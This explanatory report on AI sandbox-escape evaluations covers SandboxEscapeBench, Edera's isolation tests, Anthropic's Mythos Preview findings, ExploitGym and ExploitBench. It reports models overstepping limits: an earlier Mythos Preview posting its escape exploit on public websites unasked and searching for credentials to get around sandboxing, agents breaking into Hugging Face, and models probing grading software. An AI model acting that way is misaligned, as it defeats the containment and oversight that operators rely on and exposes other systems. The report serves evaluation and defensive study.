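Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, about two weeks after AISI released the benchmark. The team tested it along with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4-Pro and GPT-5.5. They used the original tasks and system prompt but a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

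| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All levels | Tasks solved at least once (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% | 15 |

Mythos Preview succeeded in 76 of its 90 attempts (84%). Its pass@5 was 100%, although it solved one of the level 4 tasks only once in five attempts. The other three models are too close to rank, since their Wilson intervals overlap almost completely.

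The biggest change from the first round was on the ten tasks involving software flaws. The original nine models had solved only one of them. Mythos Preview solved all ten, and each of the other new models solved six or seven. To stop any of the new models, an operator would have had to patch the host as well as configure it carefully. AISI had reported when it released the benchmark in March that no model had solved the hardest scenarios.

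Level 4 was harder than level 5 for all four models, and three of them never solved a level 4 task. Both level 4 tasks involve Kubernetes and depend on something running on the host, a routine copying job in one and a private service in the other. The model has to infer this from inside the container, which may be harder for it than adapting a well-documented kernel exploit. The experts' difficulty levels don't reliably rank how hard tasks are for models, and success at level 5 doesn't imply success at level 4.

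The model version also matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview, with cyber abilities close to those of GPT-5.5, from a much stronger April version, which Anthropic released to participants in its Project Glasswing. Marchand and colleagues used the same version as AISI did in one of its published evaluations. Epoch AI says AISI tested the April version, so the 84% probably comes from that version. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on CTF challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

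Marchand and colleagues say that Mythos Preview saturates the public benchmark. It solved all 18 tasks, so the benchmark can't show how much further its ability goes. Epoch AI describes the same problem in earlier comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Scores on many of those benchmarks were close to the maximum, which hid the April version's large lead in developing exploits.

### Crashed sandboxes

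All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures came after it had crashed its own sandbox. Five were at level 3, seven at level 4 and two at level 5. Among the other new models, crashes preceded 20 of Opus 4.6's 31 failures, 19 of GPT-5.4-Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32.

Marchand and colleagues found 75 crashes by looking for failed attempts that ended in an unbroken series of identical errors, then comparing those errors with known signs of a broken environment. In 18 of these, the virtual machine hosting the container had stopped responding, typically after a kernel exploit. Such exploits deliberately corrupt the kernel's memory, and a small mistake can crash the whole machine. The other 57 affected something closer to the model, such as the container software, a Kubernetes pod or the command line.

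If a model crashes the host VM, the real machine keeps running. But the same mistake would interrupt every container on a shared machine, so a model can do damage outside its container without retrieving a flag.

The benchmark counts a crash as a failure because it gives credit only for the flag. Once the sandbox has stopped working, the model can't run another useful command, however many tokens it has left. The software keeps prompting it to continue, and some models used the remaining turns to report the problem to the testers. Most of the refusal wording that the text search found in 36% of GPT-5.5's attempts came from the model refusing to continue in a broken environment, so these refusals did not affect its score.

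Counting crashes as failures makes sense for a single attack, since an intruder who crashes the target loses access and may alert the operator, but it is less suited to measuring the limit of a model's ability. Mythos Preview never failed while its sandbox was still working, so none of the tasks was shown to be beyond its ability. Leaving out the crashed attempts would raise its score from 84% to 100%, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-Pro to about 84%, and GPT-5.5 to about 77%. These figures are too high, because the crashes happened mainly on hard tasks that the models might have failed anyway. Restarting the sandbox after a crash and letting the model continue would give a better estimate, and would match a deployment in which the operator's software restarts failed containers automatically.

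### Comparing the two rounds

The improvement from about 50% to 84% overstates the difference between the models, because the newer ones had 40 times as many tokens and the first round showed that success rises with the token budget. Marchand and colleagues did not rerun the original nine models with 100 million tokens, so the scores combine the effects of better models and larger budgets.

The extra tokens would probably have helped some older models more than others. Opus 4.5 kept working until its budget ran out, so it might have solved more tasks with a larger one. GPT-5.2 usually gave up before using its budget, so a higher limit would have changed little unless the testers also found a way to keep it working. The paper's scaling plots allow a fairer comparison because they show what each newer model would have scored if stopped at 2.5 million tokens. The scores at 100 million tokens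 are still more relevant for deciding how strongly to isolate a model, because an attacker can buy the larger budget.

Three inconsistencies in the revised paper also affect how to read the results.

Opus 4.5's success rate appears as both 49% and 56%. In the original results, it succeeded in 44 of 90 attempts, or 49%. The 56% matches the share of tasks it solved at least once in the revised results, 10 out of 18. The revised table also gives a third figure, 52%, because it counts 44 successes in 84 attempts. Two of those successes are on a level 5 kernel task, although the text still reports no success at levels 4 and 5. Opus 4.5 solved the same task during development by using an older kernel flaw, so the two successes may not show that it could exploit the planted one.

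The paper's text also puts the median crash at 11% of the way through an attempt, while its table of crashes gives 16% for Mythos Preview. The lower figure probably covers all the newer models together, since the table lists medians of 39% for Opus 4.6, 4% for GPT-5.4-Pro and 5% for GPT-5.5. These percentages are shares of all the model's turns, including the often numerous turns after the crash, so a crash can look earlier than it was. They don't measure how much of the token budget was left.

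The paper refers to five new models but names only four. This seems to be more than a typing error, because the text counts 75 crashes while the four models in the table account for 68. The other seven could belong to a fifth model whose results the paper omits. That would not change the four models' scores, but the totals for crash types may include crashes from the unnamed model.

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published SandboxEscapeBench scores for models newer than these four. Running the public tasks on a later model could show whether it crashes its sandbox less often than Mythos Preview did, but not whether it is better at finding a way out.

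## Running the tests against gVisor, microVMs and other stronger isolation

All the scores so far come from containers that share a kernel with their host. According to Marchand and colleagues, the largest companies that serve AI models typically isolate code with gVisor or with microVMs such as Firecracker, but SandboxEscapeBench tests neither. Edera, which sells containers isolated by a hypervisor, ran the benchmark's 18 tasks on its own product and reports no escapes from a properly configured system. But the benchmark's weaknesses were planted in Docker, Kubernetes and a shared kernel, so most of them could not have worked on Edera's product for any attacker.

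### Edera's re-run

Edera runs each Kubernetes pod in a "zone", a lightweight VM with its own Linux kernel. Its hypervisor is based on Xen, which, unlike KVM, is not part of a Linux kernel. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark*, an undated page on the company's website, gives results for all 18 tasks, but the staff ran only 14, on a live Kubernetes cluster at Amazon. They judged the results of the other four from the product's design, because each needs a kernel version or container software that Edera does not use.

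| Layer | Tasks | Blocked | Mitigated | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Runtime | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Kernel | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 18 | 16 | 1 | 1 |

Edera's staff seem to have carried out these attacks themselves, since Edera mentions no model in this part of its work. It nevertheless claims that the "expected LLM escape rate" falls from about 50% to zero. The best models achieved the 50% against Docker in the first round, and Edera inferred the zero from exploits that failed or could not apply. That is fair for a model that relies on the same exploits, but no model attempted these escapes. Edera's headline that models "escaped Docker 18 times" is also wrong for the results it cites, because the nine original models solved only nine different tasks between them.

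In the hands-on tests, the staff gave a single pod full privileges, asked to see the host's processes and mounted the host's whole file system. Edera ignored the request to share processes, so the pod could see only its own. It refused to start a pod that asked for the host's network. Powerful permissions did work, but they acted on the zone's kernel. When the staff changed a kernel setting that attackers use to run programs on the host, the change affected only the zone.

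The exposure came through the mounted file system, which the staff used to read the host's password file and login keys and to write to its list of scheduled jobs. Edera considers this the operator's mistake, and by "properly configured" it means that no host folders are mounted. It advises enforcing that rule across the whole cluster. Otherwise, an agent with excessive rights over Kubernetes might request such a mount itself.

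This condition makes the comparison with Docker uneven. A properly configured, fully patched Docker host would also block all 18 tasks, since each depends on a bad setting or a published flaw. Edera's advantage is that most of the bad settings did no harm on its product, so an operator has fewer ways to allow an escape by mistake.

### Why planted flaws do not transfer

A planted weakness leads to the flag only if it lies on the boundary between the model and the host. A Docker container shares its host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel is on the boundary. If the container has its own kernel, the same exploit reaches only the guest kernel and not the flag. Two of the runtime tasks rely on flaws in runc, the program Docker uses to start containers. Those flaws are absent in Edera because it does not use runc.

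The outcome of most tasks is therefore settled before a model writes its first command. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five sandbox products in *AI Code Sandboxes* and left out replays of old exploits because they expected most of the results to be "trivial passes by architecture". They also objected that a replay tests one exploit and not the class of flaw behind it.

Once each container has its own kernel, an attacker has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, in the software that provides the VM's devices or in a channel that the operator has left open. SandboxEscapeBench plants no flaws in the hypervisor or the device software, so a score of zero would not rule out that the model could break the hypervisor in an afternoon. A carefully written hypervisor would also get the same score as a carelessly written one, provided both gave the container its own kernel.

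### What an operator gains anyway

Giving a container its own kernel makes the host safer, even if a benchmark of old flaws exaggerates the improvement. It protects the host from many kernel flaws that nobody has found yet, which patching cannot do. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 flaws published in the Linux kernel in the two years to May 2026, and 11 in the five sandbox engines combined. Most kernel flaws do not let anyone escape from a container, so the ratio between these counts is not a ratio of risk.

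A flaw called Copy Fail shows the benefit of stronger isolation. It had been in all major Linux distributions since 2017, and it lets an ordinary process become root and escape from a container. According to Bugcrowd, a security-testing company, an AI system built by the firm Theori found it in about an hour from a single prompt. Andronchik and Lokhmakov group it with flaws that affect ordinary containers directly, reach a microVM only through the guest's kernel, and largely do not apply to gVisor. On the day the flaw was published, an operator who had already switched to gVisor or microVMs would have been much safer than one who had kept Docker fully patched.

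The gain is smaller for microVMs that use KVM, because KVM is part of the host's kernel and remains part of the isolation boundary. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* makes this argument against Firecracker. Edera sells an alternative to Firecracker, but the point about KVM is correct, and the one published attempt by a model to escape from Firecracker gives it some support.

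### The evidence on Firecracker, Kata Containers and gVisor

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that attempt in a single paragraph. An engineer at the security company had GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, try to escape from Firecracker. The model froze the host by exploiting Linux kernel flaws that the kernel's developers had already fixed, but it did not escape. The engineer called Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target" than QEMU and added that the model might have succeeded with more time.

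This failure is somewhat informative because the same model had escaped from a QEMU/KVM machine in the same project, so it was evidently able and willing to attack a hypervisor. But Trail of Bits does not say how long the Firecracker test ran or how many attempts the model made. If it made only one, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate extends up to 79% (3.84/4.84). The freeze also matters because it would have stopped every other VM on a shared host.

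Edera also ran an open-ended test of its own product, separate from the 18 tasks. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 root access in a fully privileged zone and documentation of the product's architecture, then told it to read a flag on the host. Staff answered the model's questions, and only mounted host folders were off limits. Over several days, the model explored Xen's interfaces, tried to map the host's memory into the zone and looked for a hidden communication channel. It concluded that nothing had worked.

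This is better evidence about Edera's boundary than the 18 tasks are, because the model was looking for new flaws in the boundary itself. Edera also claims that the isolation held "not because the frontier model lacked capability", but one failed run cannot establish that. Opus 4.6 had solved most of the container tasks, but Edera did not show that the model could escape from any hypervisor. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6-Cyber would have provided a harder test.

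As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a model against gVisor or Kata Containers, an open-source system that runs each container in a lightweight VM. Laboratories may have run such tests privately. The result of a Kata test would depend on which VMM the operator chooses, and the default is QEMU, according to Edera. The lack of a published gVisor test is more striking because companies use gVisor so widely. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents.

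Published flaws give some indirect evidence. AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a memory error in Firecracker that could let root in the guest crash the VMM or possibly run code on the host. The error affects only an optional way of connecting devices, and running code on the host would also require an unusual setup, such as a custom guest kernel. AWS thanks Anthropic for reporting the error but does not say how Anthropic found it. The bulletin came out on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the timing alone does not show that the model found the error.

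*CVE-2026-47243* (2026), an entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a more direct flaw in Kata that let root in the guest become root on the host. In the affected configuration, the program that shares files with the guest ran on the host as root, without a sandbox or a system-call filter. The entry does not credit an AI system with finding the flaw.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov found three flaws in gVisor in their two-year window. Two leaked information about the host, one affected only the sandbox, and none allowed an escape. They found no published flaws in libkrun, a smaller microVM engine, but refused to rank it as the safest. Its developers do not run a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program malformed input to expose errors, and there are probably no published flaws because few people have looked. The same caution applies to the lack of reported escapes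 from gVisor by a model.

### What a fair test would need

Testers could still build a repeatable test by planting flaws in the new boundary, using old releases of gVisor, Kata or Firecracker that contain a known flaw. The Kata file-sharing flaw is a good candidate because it gives a direct route from guest to host. The Firecracker flaw would take more preparation because Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published exploit that uses it to take control of the host. Testers would first have to write one to show that the task can be solved.

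gVisor is harder to test this way. The only escape flaw that Andronchik and Lokhmakov list for it dates from 2018, and an attacker would normally need to defeat both the Sentry and the host's kernel. Testers could plant a flaw in each, then repeat the task with the Sentry already compromised. Comparing the results would show whether a model gets stuck at the first barrier or the second.

The outer sandbox would have to be stronger too. If the sandbox under test is a hypervisor, a second copy of the same software around it might have the same flaw. A dedicated physical machine with nothing valuable on it and tightly restricted network access would be safer. The testers would need a way to restart it remotely when the model froze it.

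To learn about the boundary that operators rely on, testers would also have to let models search current releases for unknown flaws. The model should have the source code, debugging tools, a large token budget and several independent attempts. Testers should also run it against a control target that someone is known to have escaped from, so that they don't mistake a failure on gVisor or Firecracker for a general lack of skill or effort.

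Testers should use the versions and settings that operators run. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the self-hosted edition of E2B, a product for running AI-written code, used Firecracker 1.14.1 by default, a version AWS lists as vulnerable when the optional device connection is switched on. Products of the same type can also differ considerably. E2B's Firecracker process could make only 55 different system calls to the host and gVisor's Sentry 84, while microsandbox, a microVM product built on libkrun, had no system-call filter. A failed attack on E2B would therefore be weak evidence that microsandbox is safe.

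Comparing one model with the next would still require flaws planted in pinned old releases, because maintainers will patch any flaws a model finds in an open-ended search.

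## Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview on a virtual machine monitor and a sandbox

Before announcing Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Anthropic had the model search current software, including a virtual machine monitor, for unknown flaws. The model found a way for a malicious guest to corrupt memory on the host, but could not turn it into an escape. In a separate test, an earlier version of the model broke out of a sandbox when asked to, then posted details of its exploit on public websites.

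### A flaw in a virtual machine monitor

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the VMM only as a memory-safe one in production use. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most errors in which a program reads or writes memory outside the area it should be using. That protection can't cover all of a VMM, because code that deals with hardware has to handle raw memory. Rust lets programmers mark such code as "unsafe", and the compiler then leaves part of the checking to them. The flaw was in an unsafe operation of this kind.

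The flaw let a malicious guest write out of bounds into the memory of a process on the host. Carlini and colleagues say that an attacker could easily use it for a denial-of-service attack on the host, and could conceivably use it as part of a longer attack. Mythos Preview did not produce a working exploit. The result is better described as a hole in the boundary than as an escape, because although corrupting a host process is a form of writing on the host, an attacker who can only make that process crash can't read the host's files or run code there.

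Anthropic's team used the same method to find all the flaws in its report. The team put the target software and its source code in a container without internet access, and ran the model there through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A short prompt told the model to find a security vulnerability in the software, so it was not trying to escape from a virtual machine it was running in. The model read the code, ran the software to test its suspicions and wrote a report on anything it found. To spread the search across the code, the team had the model first rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, then started separate runs, beginning with the most promising files. A final run checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

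This search measures how well the model finds flaws in isolation software when it has the source code. An agent confined by the same VMM would have to find a flaw from inside or already know of one. Carlini and colleagues don't give the cost of the VMM search, but a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

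A single flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading or overwriting a piece of memory. Modern defences, such as placing code at unpredictable addresses, make one such action of little use by itself. To escape from a VM, an attacker needs reliable control of the VMM's process. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a proof of concept shows that an attacker can reach or reproduce a bug, but not that the attacker could do harm with it.

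Anthropic's April report has cases on both sides of this distinction.

| Target | Flaws found or supplied | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|
| The VMM | A write into a host process's memory | None |
| FFmpeg, a video library | A 16-year-old memory error | None; Anthropic's team expected one to be difficult |
| Linux kernel, attacked remotely | Several memory errors | None, after several thousand scans |
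| Linux kernel, attacked from an ordinary user account | Combinations of two to four flaws | Nearly a dozen |
| Linux kernel, flaws already published | 40 that the model selected from a list of 100 | More than half of the 40 |
| FreeBSD's network file server | A 17-year-old memory error | One, giving full control of the server |

The model wrote the FreeBSD exploit without human help after the first request, so it had the general ability to write exploits. The VMM's defences may have stopped it, or the flaw may only allow a crash. It may also have needed more time, but Carlini and colleagues don't report how many attempts it made or how long they lasted. An operator who relies on that VMM can't assume the next model would fail too.

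The Linux results matter more for containers, because containers share the host's kernel. Carlini and colleagues don't report trying their exploits from inside containers, whose restrictions might have blocked some of them. The two exploits they describe in detail need a network permission that most hardened machines withhold. They say several others, for flaws not yet public, need no special permission. They also warn that defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious may become much weaker, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly.

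### Whether the VMM was Firecracker

Carlini and colleagues withheld the VMM's name because its maintainers had not yet fixed the flaw. They instead published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a document they promised to release later. Once the document is released, anyone can check it against the hash, but until then outsiders cannot use the hash to judge whether the claim is true. As of July 2026, the post still did not name the VMM.

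Firecracker is a plausible candidate. It is written in Rust, and the memory error that AWS disclosed on the day of the announcement also lets a guest write out of bounds on the host. Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026), updated on 2 November, now lists the flaw as a high-severity finding by a Claude model, but does not identify which one.

Other details match less well. Carlini and colleagues called their flaw unpatched, but AWS listed two fixed versions of Firecracker in its bulletin the same day. The post may have been written before the fix came out. AWS also describes a crash of the VMM process, which in Firecracker serves only one virtual machine, whereas Carlini and colleagues describe an attack on the host. Nobody has confirmed that the two flaws are the same. If they are, the practical danger was limited, because the flaw affected only an optional feature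 and, according to AWS, none of Amazon's own services.

The dashboard also lists a medium-severity flaw in runc, the program that starts Docker's containers. The flaw could let a malicious container image (the package of files from which a container starts) write to the host's file system. An agent in a running container doesn't normally choose its image, so it would also need a way to start new containers.

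Outside security firms have reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Their review is a useful check on Anthropic, but Anthropic hired the firms and prioritized the findings that looked most serious, so the rate may not hold for all of the nearly 38,000 candidates. Maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, about one in eight. When models find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, unpatched flaws accumulate, and someone else could exploit them even if the model that found them could not.

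### The requested sandbox escape

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the announcement, describes a test of an earlier version that staff were already using. Anthropic gave the model access to a secured "sandbox" computer. A simulated user then told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test.

The model succeeded in getting broad internet access from a system that was supposed to reach only a few chosen services, and the researcher received an unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* identifies him as Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and says the test was meant to check the sandbox's security.

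The model then posted details of its exploit on several hard-to-find but public websites. Nobody had asked it to do this, and Anthropic interprets it as an attempt to demonstrate success. The posts did not help deliver the requested message to someone outside the sandbox, and they could have shown other people how to defeat the same sandbox. Anthropic also counts gaining broad internet access among the model's more concerning actions, but this departs less clearly from the request, since the model needed some way out to send the message.

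It isn't clear which boundary the model crossed. Anthropic writes that the model escaped a "secure container" and then gained internet access from a restricted system. The model may have taken control of a host and reached the network from there, or it may have defeated only the network filter. It did not reach its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because they were on a separate system. It also did not show that it could reach Anthropic's internal services.

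Because the escape was requested, it shows the model's ability to escape more than its inclination. The system card gives some separate evidence on inclination from internal use, where earlier versions sometimes searched for credentials and tried to get around sandboxing or gain extra permissions while working on other tasks. In several cases they reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. It reports a few dozen significant incidents of all kinds, nearly all with earlier versions, but does not count the sandbox attempts separately.

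### What one success can show

The system card leaves out most of what an evaluator would need to interpret the requested escape. It does not identify the sandbox software, state whether that software was fully patched or had a planted weakness, or give the number of attempts, the success rate or the token budget.

The estimate of the model's success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. One success in one attempt gives a 95% Wilson interval of 21% to 100% for the true rate, while one success in 100 attempts gives an interval of about 0.2% to 5.4%. The model's success also gave Anthropic a reason to report this test, and readers can't tell how many uneventful tests it left out.

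Even so, one success proves that the model could escape from that sandbox, which no number of failures could have ruled out. At a success rate of just 1%, a thousand attempts would produce about ten escapes. The episode also showed that the model published the exploit after escaping. A capture-the-flag test would normally miss this behavior because it ends when the model submits the flag.

### Outside testers and the patched sandbox

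A less publicized result in the same system card comes closer to testing a well-maintained sandbox. Anthropic gave a version of Mythos Preview to unnamed outside partners for tests that included sandbox escape. They found it highly capable of escaping through known flaws and misconfigurations, which is consistent with its perfect pass@5 score on SandboxEscapeBench. In a harder test, it failed to find any new exploit in a properly configured sandbox with modern patches.

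This failure does not contradict the requested escape, because Anthropic's own sandbox may have had a mistake in its configuration or network rules and the outside testers' sandbox may have had none. Together, the two results give weak support for configuring sandboxes carefully and patching them promptly. The support is weak because the type of sandbox and the number of attempts are again not reported.

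The model may also have been capable of more than the outside testers saw. Anthropic calls their results a lower bound because performance was still improving at the token limit. The testers also had only an early snapshot, which may have been weaker than the version Anthropic later gave to its partners.

### Real targets compared with benchmark scores

Open-ended tests avoid the main weakness of SandboxEscapeBench, which is that its planted flaws and their exploits may appear in a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues focused on unknown flaws partly because a model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody had reported. The tests also target software that people use, with the defences its developers gave it. Finding a flaw in a production VMM shows that the model can find weaknesses in that kind of boundary, which a score on Docker tasks can't show.

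These tests are less precise than a benchmark, which gives each model the same tasks and budget so that its scores can show which model is better and by roughly how much. Anthropic's two results lack this common basis, so a failure on one VMM can't be compared with a success on an unidentified sandbox. Outsiders also could not easily repeat the tests. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) puts the number of organizations with access at roughly 50 and describes the announcement as accompanied by "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes."

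Anthropic was also reporting on its own product. Striking results advertise the model and help justify restricting it, though Understanding AI suggests that a shortage of computing capacity was an additional motive for the restriction. But Anthropic also published results that make the model look less capable, including the failed VMM exploit and the outside testers' failure, and it disclosed behaviour that reflects badly on its own safeguards. Its evidence is fairly convincing that the model could find flaws in isolation software and could leave at least one real sandbox, but isn't enough to estimate how often either would happen.

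The developer could fix much of this in a later system card without revealing an exploit. It would need to name the type of sandbox and its patch level, separate host escapes from network breakouts, and give the model version, token budget and number of attempts, including failures. Cheng and colleagues wanted more precise measurements than their open-ended searches could provide, but in April they found no public exploit benchmark hard enough for Mythos Preview. Over the following month, academic researchers produced two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

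## ExploitGym and ExploitBench: turning kernel and browser bugs into working exploits

ExploitGym and ExploitBench, both released in May 2026, give a model a known flaw and test whether it can build a working exploit. Mythos Preview failed at this step against the VMM. Neither benchmark was designed to measure sandbox escape, but 193 of ExploitGym's tasks target the Linux kernel, which every ordinary container depends on.

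### How a kernel exploit ends a container's isolation

The host's kernel stores a container's restrictions in memory, as records of each process's account, permissions and visible files. An attacker whose code controls the kernel can change or ignore these records, and so can read the host's files and take over its other containers without defeating each restriction separately. SandboxEscapeBench's kernel tasks rely on this method of escape.

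Many kernel flaws are less useful because they can only crash the machine, or because the container's system-call filter or missing permissions keep an attacker from reaching them. An attacker can also become root without escaping. Linux lets an ordinary process create a user namespace, where it counts as root but has no root privileges over the rest of the machine. This still helps an attacker because it opens up parts of the kernel that an ordinary process can't use, which may contain a flaw.

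### ExploitGym's 898 real flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 flaws that developers had already fixed. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 193 are in the Linux kernel, and 185 are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. University researchers designed the benchmark, with feedback from co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's agents were working on the benchmark when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

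The model receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It works in its own container and attacks a separate target, which it can restart after a crash. To succeed, it must run code with unauthorized privileges on the target and use them to read a flag. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt and rejects any success that relied on a different flaw.

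In a kernel task, the model's exploit starts inside nsjail on a target QEMU/KVM virtual machine. nsjail is a sandboxing tool that uses several of the same kernel features as Docker. The flag is on a disk that root in a user namespace can't read, so a model that retrieves it has escaped from a container-like sandbox to the virtual machine, without having to attack QEMU or KVM.

Each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with standard defences off. Wang and colleagues then repeated only the solved tasks with the defences on. The table gives the number of successes with the defences off and on.

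| Model | All tasks (898) | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 → 45 | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 → 21 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 → 3 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 → 0 | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 |
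| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview had the highest total, but GPT-5.5 completed more of the kernel tasks (11% against 6%). Their 95% Wilson intervals overlap (8% to 17% and 4% to 11%), so the order could be partly luck. No other model exploited more than one kernel flaw. Wang and colleagues explain that the layout of the kernel's memory is hard to predict because every process on the machine uses it. Many kernel flaws also depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong.

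The totals understate what the two leading models could do. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, whereas Opus 4.6 had almost stopped improving after 30 minutes. Some of the 898 flaws may also be impossible to exploit, since the benchmark, unlike SandboxEscapeBench, doesn't have a reference exploit for every task. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, which is 17% of the total but may be a larger, unknown share of the solvable ones.

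The judge's rule lowers the totals further. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, often through a different flaw near the intended one. In a few cases, a model set aside the supplied flaw as useless and searched the source code for another. As with SandboxEscapeBench's unintended routes, the flag counts are more relevant to containment than the judge's totals.

The gap between 157 and 120 shouldn't carry much weight either. Anthropic helped run the tests of Mythos Preview, using a judge based on one of its own models. Humans checked the judge's decisions on 58 attempts and found two mistakes. In both, the judge had accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw. Wang and colleagues also say Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, while Cheng and colleagues say in Anthropic's post on exploit measurement that all models had identical prompts.

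### What the defences stopped

All three kinds of target had address randomization, which puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory. For ordinary programs, Wang and colleagues also switched on stack canaries, secret values that reveal when an attacker has overwritten nearby data. V8 also had its own memory sandbox, and the kernel blocked the creation of user namespaces without special permission.

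Across all seven models, 15% of the successes on ordinary programs survived with the defences on, compared with 23% of those on V8 and 33% of those on the kernel. The kernel figure represents only 12 of 36 successes, and GPT-5.5 achieved eight of those 12. In one case, GPT-5.4 turned a V8 bug that caused only a harmless error in the release build into full code execution, but it failed on the same bug once the defences were back on.

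Wang and colleagues switched on all the defences for a target together, so their results don't show how much each one contributed. Some of the decline may also be due to chance, because they did not run the test without defences a second time for comparison. The benchmark has a separate switch for each defence, so other researchers could address both problems. For people who run containers, the most useful experiment would be to test the user-namespace ban alone, because they can choose that setting themselves.

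### ExploitBench's ladder

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, with V8's normal defences on. For each flaw, the model gets the patch that fixed it but no input that triggers it. The model has up to 300 turns and can submit any number of partial exploits. Software checks each one for 16 abilities, arranged in five tiers from running the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choice.

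One of the defences, the V8 sandbox, is a boundary inside the memory of a single program, so it isn't a sandbox in the same sense as a container. V8 keeps a web page's JavaScript objects in an isolated region of memory so that a bug that corrupts this region can't easily affect the rest of the process. An attacker who gets past the boundary and runs code controls the V8 process but has not yet reached the rest of the computer. Cheng and colleagues compare this to controlling one browser tab.

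The table shows, for five of the nine tested models, how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage in at least one of three runs. The last two rows split the top tier into its two abilities.

| Stage | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Trigger the bug | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 5 |
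| Gain some control inside the V8 sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Reach memory outside the V8 sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirect the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run arbitrary code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail test would have recorded only the last row and given four of these models the same score of zero. The ladder shows that Haiku 4.5 could rarely trigger a bug, while Gemini 3.1 Pro often gained some control over V8's memory but did not get past the V8 sandbox. Evaluators who track successive models this way can see which step is still missing before any model completes an exploit, but not how soon a model will manage it. Reaching the lowest stage reveals little, because the patch points to the flawed code.

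More turns might not have helped the weaker models. Failed runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left, and Lee and Brumley conclude that reasoning ability was the main limit. The software around the model also mattered. In a second version of the test, automatic messages urged models to submit partial work and keep going. GPT-5.5 then gained some control inside the V8 sandbox for 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. The table shows zero flaws for which GPT-5.5 ran arbitrary code, but it did so for one flaw when it used OpenAI's own coding tool.

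The checks are automatic and don't depend on an AI judge. The grading software uses new random secrets and memory layouts in each of three rounds, and a model gets credit for an exploit ability only if it succeeds in all three. As a result, 429 submissions that contained fixed memory addresses failed. An audit found 19 serious cases in which models tried and failed to inspect the grading software or gain extra privileges in their own container. *exploitbench eval*, a version of the benchmark for Inspect, turns off the container's network and warns operators that a setting that blocks new privileges does not provide complete isolation.

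### What Anthropic's post adds

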